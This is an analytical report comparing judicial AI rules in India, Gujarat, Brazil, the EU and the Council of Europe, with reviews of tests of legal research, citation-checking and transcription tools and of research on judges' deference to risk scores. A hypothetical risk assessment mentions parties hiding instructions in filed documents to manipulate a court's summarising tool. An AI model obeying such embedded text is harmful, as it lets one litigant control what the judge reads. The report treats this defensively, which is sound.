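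The draft requires courts to audit every tool in-house at least once a year, and no outside company may receive source code or data for an audit. This protects confidential material, but it means the people checking the tool work for the institution that approved it. An annual audit also doesn't help much if a supplier updates the underlying model in between, although the draft allows the authority to order audits more often.

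Incident reports could fill part of that gap. Incidents include events that create a substantial risk of harm, even if no harm follows. An invented precedent in a research note probably counts, even if a clerk finds it before the judge relies on it. The supervising officer must immediately report any fault with potential legal consequences, and the High Court's AI secretariat must pass the lessons on to the other High Courts. But the officer may be reporting her own failure to check, so a court that wants honest reports will have to avoid treating them as confessions.

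Tools already in use would get a review within a year of the rules taking effect. Every High Court would also need a tested plan for working without AI, so that it can switch off a faulty tool.

### Gujarat: no AI judgments, even with review

The High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, released a much stricter policy on 4 April 2026 (Prasad, 2026, *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*). TaxGuru, a website on tax and company law, reproduces the text. The policy covers judges, staff and interns, on court computers and personal devices used for court work, and treats any violation as misconduct.

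Judges in Gujarat may use AI for legal research if they check every citation against an authoritative source, and they may use it to correct the grammar and improve the language of a draft. They may not use it to write a judgment, "even if subsequently reviewed by a judge". Most other rules, including the national draft, rely on a judge's review to make a risky use acceptable. Gujarat's High Court evidently doubts that review is enough. Its policy warns of "gradual over-reliance" and "less use of human mind", and a judge who relies too much on software will also review its work badly.

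The policy is equally strict about evidence. Software may transcribe testimony, subject to a judge's certificate, but it may not summarise the testimony, sort the exhibits or filter them for relevance. There is good reason for this restriction, because summarising testimony means deciding which parts matter. But the policy is inconsistent, because it lets a judge ask AI for the outline of a judgment if she then reviews and rewrites it in full. Outlining a judgment also means deciding what matters. If the outline has no heading for an issue, such as a leaking roof, the judge may give that issue less thought.

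Officers who rely on summaries of other documents must first read the originals. The summaries are then useful mainly for remembering what the documents say or finding a passage again in a long file.

Gujarat's Chief Justice, Sunita Agarwal, said in May that the aim was to protect public trust, not to prohibit AI, according to LiveLaw's *Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making 'Risky'* (2026). The High Court of Punjab and Haryana has gone further and told its trial judges not to use AI tools to write judgments or even for legal research, News Arena reports.

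It is unclear how much of either policy could remain in force under the national rules. High Courts could add directions that don't conflict with the national minimum standards, but they would have to justify each restriction as reasonable. Gujarat's policy is also subject to any direction from the Supreme Court. High Courts could probably justify a ban on AI-written judgments, but would find it harder to justify a ban on using AI for legal research, which the national draft expressly permits.

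### Brazil: each court grades its own tools

Under *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), issued by Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), the court that builds or buys an AI tool assesses whether its risk is high or low. The court considers the possible effect on fundamental rights, the complexity of the model, the amount of sensitive data, and the tool's intended and possible uses. High-risk tools need regular audits and continuous monitoring.

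A court that has spent money on a tool has an interest in a low risk grade. The resolution therefore allows a national committee to change the grade, on its own initiative or at someone's reasoned request, and to order a study of the tool's effects on rights. If there are signs of a violation, the bar association and the public prosecutors can see these studies and ask the committee to consider an audit. This is an advantage over the Indian draft, because lawyers who contest a tool's output every week are likely to notice problems that an in-house auditor would miss.

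The CNJ's *Anexo da Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) lists the high-risk tasks. The first is identifying behavioural profiles of people or groups, though some profiling can qualify for a lower risk grade. The second is helping to judge whether evidence is suitable and how much weight it deserves in contested cases. A Brazilian court may therefore use AI, under supervision, for something close to what Gujarat forbids. The national committee must review the high-risk list at least once a year.

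Brazil bans some uses whatever the safeguards. Its courts may not use tools whose results nobody can revise, tools that read emotions from biometric data, or tools that rank people by behaviour or social situation to assess their claims or testimony. They also may not support a decision with predictions of crime or reoffending based on personality or behaviour. India's ban on risk scores is broader, covering their use "for any purpose in Court processes". Brazil's wording might allow a score that a court used only to plan its workload.

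Under the resolution, if a permitted tool later falls under one of the bans, the court must stop using it and record why. The court must also withdraw a tool if it finds discriminatory bias that it cannot remove.

### The EU AI Act: judicial research is high-risk

The EU AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. High-risk systems are legal, but they bring duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Systems for purely ancillary administrative tasks, such as anonymising judgments, are not high-risk because they don't affect how a court decides an individual case.

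India lists legal research as a permitted task, while Europe classes it as high-risk. The difference is smaller than it looks, because India also requires approval, an assessment and a yearly audit. But a search tool that leaves out the leading case can change the result even when the judge writes the whole judgment. The European classification reflects this risk, which a list of permitted tasks can obscure.

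Courts don't have to comply with the high-risk duties yet. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the same date for everything on the list that includes the court provisions. The Act's bans already apply. One prohibits predicting that a person will commit a crime when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits, which is narrower than the Indian ban on risk scores.

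People will disagree about which tools are high-risk and which are ancillary. A tool that summarises the builder's claim and the homeowner's defence does more than administration, because the judge will learn the facts from it. But the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts some systems on the high-risk list if they pose no significant risk, including those that only perform a preparatory task or improve work a person has already finished. A supplier could describe a summary as preparatory. The court should look at how judges use the summary, including whether they still read the file, because the supplier's description won't show this.

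### The Council of Europe: start with the problem

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a body that works on the efficiency of courts, known as CEPEJ. In December 2025 it adopted CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025). They are recommendations, but they set out more fully than the other texts what a court should do before it deploys a tool:

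- Identify the problem, then compare ordinary software with AI and choose the least risky solution that works.
- Assess the risks and the likely effects on rights.
- Check whether the court is ready, train its staff, write safety procedures and set up an oversight committee.
- Agree with the supplier on who can use the data, when it must be destroyed and who is liable for a failure.
- Run a pilot with measurable goals and a way to reverse it.

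The guidelines' first step requires whoever proposes generative AI to explain why something simpler won't do, which is close to the opposite of India's presumption that whoever refuses a tool has to justify the refusal. For example, a language model that summarises files quickly is the wrong purchase if judges wait three days for a file because two databases don't exchange data.

CEPEJ recommends introducing AI in three phases. The first covers administrative support, such as extracting names and dates, answering simple procedural questions, and transcribing hearings after they end. In the second, tools can help draft routine orders and build chronological indexes of large files. The third phase requires good results from the earlier ones, separate approval for each step, and a defined way to reverse each step. In this phase, tools first suggest relevant case law and summarise pleadings and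 appeals. Only later do they draft texts that apply case law, and only in highly standardised procedures.

The guidelines put summaries after routine orders and require a judge to verify that each summary matches the original. This is surprising, because many courts regard summaries as an easy place to start, and the judiciary in England and Wales included them among its lower-risk pilots. I think the sequence is defensible, because errors stand out in the fixed form of a routine order, while a misleading summary looks like a good one.

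Courts have not generally followed that order. CEPEJ surveyed its network in October 2025, and 46 percent of the 33 respondents reported generative AI in their courts. They mentioned summarising and other editorial help most often. Some of these courts may have worked through the earlier phases first, but they seem more likely to have begun with what a general-purpose assistant already offered.

The guidelines suggest piloting AI on payment orders, small claims, standard fines and similar cases in which all the evidence is in documents. The builder's claim for an unpaid bill might qualify, but not once the homeowner calls a surveyor to give evidence about the roof. In cases that involve children, detention or fundamental rights, AI should provide only technical support.

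The guidelines are less consistent about whether judges may refuse AI. They rule out compulsory use and give judges a right to opt out of suggestions. But they also recommend that procedural law determine when the system runs, so that no judge has to switch it on.

The table compares how three of these texts treat the same tasks.

| Task | India's draft | Gujarat's policy | CEPEJ's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
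| Transcribing a hearing | Permitted if an officer certifies it | Permitted if a judge certifies it | First phase |
| Finding precedents | Permitted with approval | Permitted if the judge checks every citation | Third phase |
| Summarising testimony | No separate rule | Banned | No separate rule |
| Drafting a judgment | Needs specific approval | Banned, even with review | End of the third phase, standardised cases only |
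| Scoring the risk of reoffending | Banned | Banned in bail and sentencing | Listed among unsuitable uses |

### Draft rulings: who writes first

The texts agree on transcripts and largely on risk scores, and they disagree most about draft rulings. Much of the disagreement is about whether the judge or the software should work first.

When the software works on a case before the judge does, it reads the claim, the defence and the attachments, lists the disputed points and searches for the relevant law. It then writes a draft, ideally with a link from each statement to its source. The judge reads the draft, checks it against the file, changes what she disagrees with and signs it. The Los Angeles Superior Court, one of the largest trial courts in the United States, has piloted a tool for judges called Learned Hand.

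Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, works in the opposite order, writing first and using AI to check afterwards. In the builder's case, a judge working this way would read the file, decide that the roof was defective and write her reasons before asking the software whether she had overlooked an argument, confused two dates or added up the repair costs wrongly.

An error by the software is more likely to affect the judgment when the software writes the draft than when it checks one the judge has written. If it drafts the judgment and misses the homeowner's argument that the builder sued too late, the judge will notice only if she remembers the argument or goes back to the file. If it is checking her own draft, the error matters only if she missed the argument too. An invented precedent is also easier to catch when the software is checking, because it appears as a suggested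 change rather than as one of twenty citations in a finished text.

Writing first also leaves a record of what the judge thought before she saw any AI output. If she changes the result after the AI's check, she can compare the versions and ask herself why. A judge who starts from an AI draft has no earlier version of her own, so it is hard for her or anyone else to tell how much the draft influenced her.

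The drawback is that writing first saves much less time. A judge who writes every judgment herself and then reads a list of comments may even take longer than before. Checking can also give false comfort, because the tool can miss omissions. The extra time is probably worth it in a contested case. But requiring the judge to write first would protect very little in an undefended claim on an unpaid invoice, where the order follows a standard form.

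A court could therefore sort draft rulings by type of case. It might let the software go first where the form is fixed and nobody disputes the facts, and require the judge to go first where she has to weigh evidence or exercise discretion. This is roughly CEPEJ's last phase. The court would also need a rule for cases that change category, because a defendant may file a defence to a previously undefended claim the day before the hearing.

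### A risk assessment for a summarising tool

In this hypothetical example, a civil court wants software to summarise the claim and the defence before each hearing. The tool runs inside the court's own network, and the court expects it to produce 500 summaries a month. The figures in this example are invented, and a real court would have to get its own by testing the tool.

| What goes wrong | Harm | Likelihood per summary | Who would notice | Safeguard |
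|---|---|---|---|---|
| An argument is missing | The judge decides without considering it | 2 in 100 | The losing party, if the judgment is silent on it | List every claim and defence with its paragraph number |
| One side's allegation appears as fact | The judge starts from that side's account | 3 in 100 | Probably nobody | Attribute every statement to a party |
| A date or amount is wrong | The award or time limit is wrong | 1 in 100 | Either side's lawyer | Link each figure to the page it came from |
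| The tool obeys a hidden instruction in a filed document | One side controls the summary | Unknown | Nobody who reads the visible page | Detect and remove hidden text before processing |

The most frequent fault in this example, stating a party's claim as fact, is also one of the hardest to notice. The tool writes "the roof leaks" where the file has only "the defendant claims that the roof leaks", and nobody comments. A wrong amount, however, prompts someone to write to the court. If the court relied on complaints to measure the risk, it would conclude that the tool mainly got numbers wrong.

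Hidden instructions need separate treatment because they are deliberate. CEPEJ warns that parties may embed invisible text in a document to manipulate a court's software. A test on old case files would find no such text, since nobody had a reason to hide instructions in them, but it could start to appear as soon as lawyers learned that the court used the tool.

The remaining risk depends on the judges as much as on the software. If two in 100 summaries leave out an argument, a court that produces 500 summaries a month will have ten with an omission. If judges read the pleadings in full in nine cases out of ten and catch the omission whenever they do, one omission a month goes unnoticed. If after a year they read them in full in only half the cases, five go unnoticed, even though the software is just as accurate. The court therefore has to monitor whether judges still open the original pleadings,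 preferably using totals for the whole court so that the figures can't be used to rank individual judges.

The simplest safeguard is to require judges to read every pleading, as Gujarat does, but then the tool saves hardly any time. A court could instead require judges to read the claim and the defence, which are short in most small cases, and let them use summaries to navigate the attachments. A judge who wants to rely on an attachment in her ruling would read the relevant pages. Litigants without lawyers need more protection, because they are less likely to notice that a judgment does not address one of their arguments. In their cases, a clerk could check the summary against the file before the judge sees the summary.

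The court should decide what would make it stop using the tool before the tool goes into use, when nobody depends on it yet. Each month a clerk could compare 100 randomly chosen summaries with the files and count those that leave out an argument. If the tool performs as expected, there will be about two. The court might suspend the tool if there were six or more. A tool performing as expected would reach that threshold in fewer than two months out of 100, while one whose true error rate had risen to eight percent would reach it in about four months out of five. A smaller sample would take less time to check but would miss more real increases in the error rate.

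Some failures should stop the tool after a single occurrence, such as a hidden instruction that gets through or a ruling that overlooked an argument because the summary left it out. The court should name one person who can suspend the tool the same day, without first asking the supplier or the committee that approved it. Judges then work from the file until someone has found the cause and a new sample of 100 has stayed below the limit.

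## Testing tools for invented cases and other errors

A court that wants real figures for its risk assessment has to decide what counts as an error and then test the tool. A single error rate doesn't show what kinds of errors the tool makes or how serious they are. For example, a research tool may never invent a case but still cite real ones for points they don't support. A transcript can be 99 percent correct and still turn a denial into a confession.

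### What a citation check can catch

An automatic citation check finds the references in a text and looks each one up in a database of judgments. More advanced checks also use a language model to compare each judgment with the text's description of it. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, and her clerks use AI to check for invented cases before they send out orders, according to the ABA Journal.

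| Error | Does an automatic citation check catch it? | How a person can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Usually, if the database is complete | Look it up in a second database |
| The quotation is wrong | Usually, if the database has the full text | Search the judgment for the quoted words |
| The case is real but doesn't support the point | Sometimes | Read the relevant part of the judgment |
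| A summary leaves out a fact | No | Compare the summary with the file |
| A transcript contains a misheard word | No | Listen to the recording |

Liu and colleagues tested several AI checkers on short texts, most of them excerpts from American appeal briefs in which they had planted errors. GPT-5 found 84 percent of the errors with search tools and 58 percent without them. With search tools, it caught 95 percent of altered quotations, even though the researchers had changed only a word or two in each. It did worst on wrong page numbers, catching 53 percent, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

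The same checker raised many false alarms, and only 41 percent of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, was correct in 76 percent of its flags but found only 63 percent of the errors. Some false alarms came from gaps in the database. The test included 132 correct citations that could not be found in CourtListener, a free collection of American judgments. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged a quarter. A court should therefore connect its checker to the most complete database it has and treat "not found" as a reason to look further.

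A real case that doesn't support the point it is cited for is harder to detect than an invented one. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an American public defender gives the example of asking a commercial research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case that doesn't show this. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

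Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether language models could spot this kind of error when given the cited text. He altered real citations by either replacing the case with an unrelated one or changing only the page number. The fourteen model configurations caught 93 to 100 percent of the unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 percent in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in lawyers' briefs. They often accepted a wrong page because it was on the right topic. For example, a page about what an employer owes a dismissed worker looks relevant to a sentence about the notice the worker should have had, even if the page doesn't mention notice.

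Verma's results also show that stricter checkers raise more false alarms. On court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 4 percent of the good citations but missed almost two-thirds of the wrong pages. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages, 61 percent, but also flagged a third of the good citations. When told to verify the support on the cited page, the models caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

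### The Stanford study of 2024

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of commercial legal research tools. Suppliers had advertised that their tools avoided hallucinations by searching a legal database before answering. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't later select the ones the tools got wrong. There were 80 general research questions, 70 whose answers depended on the place or date, 30 that asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 that contained a mistaken assumption about the law.

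Between March and May 2024, researchers put legal questions to Lexis+ AI and to two products from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Legal experts marked the answers by hand. Another marker, who had not seen the first marks, assessed a random sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original result for 85 percent of them. Anyone planning a test should expect some disagreement, since lawyers can differ about whether a case supports a point.

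The researchers assessed separately whether each answer was correct and whether its sources supported it. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it failed either test, which is a stricter definition than the suppliers use. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it cited a real case by a different judge. The citation was "hallucination-free" in the suppliers' narrower sense because the link worked, but the answer was useless.

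Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in more than one in six answers, and Westlaw's tool did so in one in three. Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete answers to over 60 percent of the questions. A tool can have a lower hallucination rate because it answers fewer questions, so a test should also report refusals. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for false statements.

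*"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on the legal research website LLRX, advises caution about these rates because the products have changed since the study. A judge shouldn't assume that today's Westlaw is still wrong a third of the time, or that the problem has gone away.

### Newer results for legal research

The newer tests of commercial tools give very different results. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the American states. Westlaw's survey tool got 58 percent right and Lexis+ AI 64 percent, compared with the 50 percent that answering yes every time would have got.

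Westlaw's tool found 91 percent of the provisions that exist, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29 percent of the provisions, though a smaller share of its "yes" answers, 31 percent, were wrong. A judge using Westlaw's tool would have to check that each provision it reports exists, while a judge using Lexis+ AI would have to search for provisions it missed.

The test was demanding because it required comparing fifty states, which few trial judges need to do. It was also not entirely even-handed. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to shorten the background they gave it. They also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build, and it scored 83 percent. After finding errors in the official answers, they corrected STARA's score to 92 percent but did not correct the commercial tools' scores.

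*VLAIR*, a 2025 study by the AI testing company Vals AI, was much more favourable. Three legal research tools and ChatGPT answered 200 questions from American law firms, and 78 to 81 percent of the answers were accurate. They also scored higher overall than lawyers working without generative AI. But neither Westlaw nor Lexis took part, suppliers could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant was a customer of Vals AI. Allowing withdrawals probably raised the average, because suppliers with poor results had the most reason to withdraw.

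Most of these questions had an answer that the tool could find. In practice, a judge may ask for a precedent that doesn't exist. Demir tested this in October 2026 with 5,314 passages from American court opinions, each citing a case. The model had to choose which of five short statements described what the cited court had decided, or answer "none of these". For 1,670 of the passages, Demir had replaced the correct statement with one from another case.

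Six generative models still chose one of the five statements in 38 to 86 percent of those items. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate and GPT-4o-mini, an older model, had the highest. All six were small, inexpensive models, and those with a reasoning setting ran at a low one, so larger models might do better. Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option and write no text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong statement in 30 percent of the items without a correct one, but it answered "none of these" in 26 percent of the items that had one. Accepting Gemini's answer only when a decision model agreed halved the number of wrong citations. Items on which the two disagreed went to a person for review.

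A court could use the same method by having a clerk check every citation on which two models disagree. But two models can make the same mistake, so the clerk should also check some citations on which they agree.

### Summaries and transcripts

Researchers seem to have tested AI summaries of court documents much less than legal research tools. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) covers summaries of testimony that lawyers take before trial. It treats some errors as unavoidable and focuses on showing a human reviewer which facts are missing and which claims the original does not support.

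A court can turn this approach into a test. In the builder's case, a lawyer first lists the facts a judge would need, such as the price, the date the builder finished and the date of the first complaint about the roof, and counts how many are missing from the summary. She then checks each statement in the summary against the file and counts those she cannot find there. The court needs both counts because a supplier can reduce omissions by making the summary longer, which creates more room for false statements.

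Speech recognition has a standard measure, the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

The word error rate gives every word the same weight. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, give the example of a speaker who says "I was at home". The transcripts "I was home" and "I was not at home" each get one word wrong against the four spoken, so both have an error rate of 25 percent, although only the second destroys an alibi.

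The best transcription systems on a popular public leaderboard have an average error rate of about 4.4 percent. Harrington and colleagues tested software on recordings of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester with regional accents, some of whom had a Punjabi language background. Errors made up about 10 percent of the transcripts, even though the men spoke in a quiet room, each with his own microphone. Most of the wrongly transcribed words or phrases changed the meaning. The software also produced text for 57 of the 69 passages that the researchers could not make out, and left out the other twelve without marking the gap. A court reporter would normally mark such passages as inaudible.

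Recordings with background noise are even harder to transcribe. In *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026), a transcription system had an error rate of 32 percent on audio from body-worn cameras. The sample was only 484 words, so the figure is rough. Software that cleaned up the sound made the transcription worse, which is a reason to test with unprocessed courtroom recordings.

Correcting the machine's transcript is a poor way to measure its errors. Harrington and colleagues cite research showing that people who have read a transcript tend to hear its words in the recording. Their reference transcript began as a corrected machine version, so their 10 percent error figure may be slightly too low. To test a tool, someone should type out a few minutes of each hearing from the recording without seeing the machine's transcript.

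According to Harrington and colleagues, Britain's Ministry of Justice publishes estimates of how much time its transcription tool for probation meetings saves, but no figures on the tool's accuracy.

On 19 March 2026, US Senators Roger Wicker and Peter Welch introduced the *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026*, a bill on speech tools in courts. It would create a task force of 15 members, 11 of them from outside the federal government and without ties to AI companies. The task force would report within 18 months on whether the tools affect the accuracy of court records and whether they alter the words of people with accents or speech impediments. It would also consider whether each record should identify the tool, its version and any changes it made. The National Court Reporters Association, whose members make transcripts for a living, supports the bill, according to MeriTalk.

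The bill would only produce a study, and courts that already use speech tools don't need to wait for it. They can start recording which version of the tool produced each transcript, so that if they find a fault, they know which transcripts to check.

### Designing a test for a court

A court in Gujarat or Leeds can use the published tests as a guide to method, but their results can't show how a tool will handle that court's cases. The court should take test material from the files of its own closed cases, including bad scans, handwritten letters and long emails from litigants without lawyers. Recent cases are best, since older published judgments may be in a model's training data.

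The test should also include questions that have no good answer. A lawyer can ask for a precedent that does not exist, or build a mistake about the law into the question. The tools in the Stanford study handled such mistakes comparatively well, but those that Das and colleagues tested had trouble with them, so a court can't predict how its own tool will do.

At least two lawyers should agree on the correct answers and sources before anyone runs the tool, because a fluent answer may influence what they regard as correct. The supplier should not see the questions. The court also needs a rule for correcting the agreed answers, because experts make mistakes. The official answers that Afane and colleagues used came from government lawyers who spend over six months on each edition, yet the lawyers had missed five states for one type of programme. The court should apply any correction to every tool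 in the test, whether it raises or lowers the score.

Markers should not know who or what produced an answer. Vals AI removed identifying details and gave each answer to at least two lawyers or law librarians. A court could do the same and mix in answers by a clerk working without AI. Without that comparison, the court can't tell whether a tool that misses 5 percent of the important facts does worse than a clerk.

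The markers should grade the law and the language separately. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), AI systems wrote judgments for the exam that qualifies members of a Polish appeal board. Every system scored zero for its use of legal provisions, but the examiners thought the style and language exceptionally good, so a combined mark would have hidden how badly the systems had used the law.

Each task needs its own pass mark, which the court should set before seeing the results. For legal research, it might require no invented cases in 300 citations. For summaries, it might allow 2 percent of the listed facts to be missing, but none that could change the outcome. A transcript for a judge's private notes can contain more errors than one that will become the official record. The court should apply the pass mark for transcripts to each accent group separately, since a tool can do well on average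 but badly for some speakers.

A small test can easily miss a rare error. If a tool makes no errors in 100 citations, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent. The court needs about 300 citations without an error to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1 percent. Because a language model's answers vary, the court should also run each question several times, as Vals AI did.

A test result applies only to the version tested. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that studies of legal AI appear slowly while the tools change quickly, and that each study covers particular tools and tasks at one point in time. The court's contract should require the supplier to announce updates in advance, and the court should repeat the test before judges use the new version. Most of the questions can stay the same so that results can be compared, but some should be new in case the supplier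 has learned the old ones from the court's usage records.

### How many errors remain after checking

Suppose, for illustration, that judges use a tool to draft 1,000 rulings with 12 citations each, and that 1 percent of the citations are false. The drafts then contain 12,000 citations, of which 120 are false. If the judges and their clerks catch and remove 95 percent of the false citations, 6 remain in the final rulings.

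The tool saves 40 minutes on each draft, but checking the draft's 12 citations takes 24 minutes, at two minutes each. The net saving is 16 minutes per ruling, or about 267 hours over 1,000 rulings, compared with 667 hours if the court skips the checks. Saving this time does not necessarily mean that the court will decide more cases.

The result changes quickly if people check less carefully:

| Checking time per ruling | Share of false citations caught | False citations left in 1,000 rulings | Net time saved per ruling |
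|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 95% | 6 | 16 minutes |
| 12 minutes | 80% | 24 | 28 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 50% | 60 | 34 minutes |
| None | 0% | 120 | 40 minutes |

A court that measures only the time a tool saves will get its best figures when nobody checks the tool's output. It should always report the time saved together with the error rate.

Careful checking takes a lot of time, however. Increasing it from 12 to 24 minutes per ruling takes the court another 200 hours and removes 18 more false citations, or about 11 hours for each. That is a lot for a citation that supports an undisputed point, but little compared with an appeal over a ruling that rests on a false precedent. It makes sense to spend most of the time on the citations that the result depends on.

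Two minutes is also optimistic for some errors. It is enough time to open a case and search for a quotation, but often not enough to work out whether the case supports the point. If each citation took three minutes and twenty seconds, checking would use up the entire 40 minutes. A judge who has to read several unfamiliar cases may well be slower with the tool than without it.

An automatic check could do part of the work. If it caught 84 percent of the false citations, as GPT-5 did in the test by Liu and colleagues, about 19 would be left. If people then caught 95 percent of those, about one would remain. The actual number would probably be higher, because errors that software misses tend to be harder for people to find too, and a clerk who relies on the software may check less carefully.

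False alarms would also take time. Even at the 4 percent rate that Verma measured for Claude Opus 4.6, the lowest in his test on court opinions, the checker would wrongly flag about 490 of the 11,880 good citations. Even if it also caught all 120 false ones, four out of five flags would be wrong, and the clerks would still have to take every flag seriously.

The share of false citations can also rise after an update. Among the ChatGPT models that Liu and colleagues compared, it was 1.2 percent for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o and 6.6 percent for the later GPT-5.1. If an update to the court's drafting tool raised the rate from 1 to 5 percent, the 1,000 drafts would contain 600 false citations instead of 120. If people still caught 95 percent of them, 30 would remain in the rulings instead of 6.

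## Whether judges defer to what the machine suggests

Checking citations keeps false statements out of a ruling, but an AI suggestion can change the result even when all its citations are correct. The official rules in China, England and Wales, and Spain all leave the decision to the judge. These rules make clear who is responsible, but not how much the suggestion influenced the judge. To find that out, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without a suggestion.

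Two tendencies could undermine the assurance that "the judge decides". Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or proposal one sees. Reading the whole file carefully largely protects a judge from automation bias, but anchoring may still bring her sentence closer to the machine's suggestion than it would otherwise have been.

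Judges are susceptible to anchoring in general. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists several experiments in which judges or jurors showed it. Thomson Reuters' *invisible judgments* mentions another, with 167 American magistrate judges, though the company sells AI tools to lawyers and courts and argues that good ones can make judges more aware of such influences. It is less certain how strongly AI tools anchor judges in real cases. Most of the evidence concerns risk scores, because some American judges have had to consult them for years and court records later show whether a defendant missed court or was arrested again.

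### Kentucky and Virginia: laws that require a score

Until June 2011, Kentucky judges could ignore the risk scores of defendants awaiting trial, according to the slides *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. A new state law then required judges to consider the score when first setting bail, and it made release without a financial bond the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could depart from the default but had to give a reason.

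Many judges did depart from it. In a brief published by the American Constitution Society (2018), the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac report that the median judge released only 37 percent of the defendants concerned without monetary bail. Stevenson's own study of the law found that it changed how judges set bail but raised the share of defendants released only slightly, and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. Most judges did not follow the score even though they had to consult it and explain any departures.

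Virginia uses a scoring tool at sentencing, adopted in the early 2000s, to identify people convicted of nonviolent offences who might safely get an alternative to prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but detected no reduction in imprisonment or improvement in public safety. In the 2019 version of the paper, they reported that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

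According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all helped to predict whether Virginia's judges would depart from the recommendations. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black defendants got longer ones. Young people get higher risk scores because they reoffend more, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, which explains their leniency towards the young. There is no such innocent explanation for race. The freedom to override a score let judges correct for something it left out, but it also left room for bias.

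Judges may have departed from some recommendations because their county had no treatment programme to send people to. Garrett and Monahan (2020) surveyed Virginia's judges in *Judging Risk* and considered whether the availability of treatment explains how much they rely on the tool.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

The influence of the scores is hard to isolate when a new law takes effect, because other things change at the same time. Kosuke Imai and colleagues avoided this problem in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) by running a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A court employee numbered cases in the order they came in, which effectively randomised whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA consists of three risk scores, which the county combined with other considerations into a recommendation on bail.

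In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the defence lawyer sometimes described the person's job and family ties. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Cases entered the study over 30 months between 2017 and 2019.

Judges who saw the recommendation followed it about 70 percent of the time. That figure alone can't show whether they deferred to it, because a judge who has never seen the recommendation will often agree with it too after looking at the same charges and criminal record. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a follow-up study, therefore compares the recommendations with the decisions of both the judges who saw them and those who did not.

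In the 1,891 cases analysed, seeing the PSA made no significant difference to how often judges were too strict or too lenient, measured by whether defendants reoffended. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that this also held across gender and race. The trial's first analysis had found tentative signs that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

The follow-up also estimated that Dane County judges would have made more mistakes by always following the recommendation than by working alone. This was mainly because the recommendation called for cash bail for more people who would not have reoffended.

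The trial doesn't rule out that the scores had some influence. If half the cases were in each group, a trial of this size could easily miss a change of three percentage points. The same judges also handled cases with and without the PSA. After seeing enough scores, a judge might start to apply the logic behind them to cases without scores, which would make the two groups look more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges and the Dane County data to examine how far such reactions can distort a trial's results.

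*Triage Score* (2026) describes a second trial, in four Utah counties, in which researchers randomised by defendant, so that a person arrested twice stayed in the same group. Utah judges make the first decision on release from an electronic file, without a hearing, and the researchers could see everything the judge saw. This setting is closer to how a judge would use an AI summary, alone at a screen with no defendant or lawyer present to contradict it.

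### Why judges set the scores aside

One reason judges may not defer to risk scores is that the scores are only moderately accurate. Researchers often measure accuracy by pairing defendants who went on to offend or miss court with defendants who did not, and counting how often the first had the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found figures between 64 and 73 percent for six pretrial tools. A judge who has seen several defendants rated low-risk come back under arrest may reasonably stop paying much attention to the scores.

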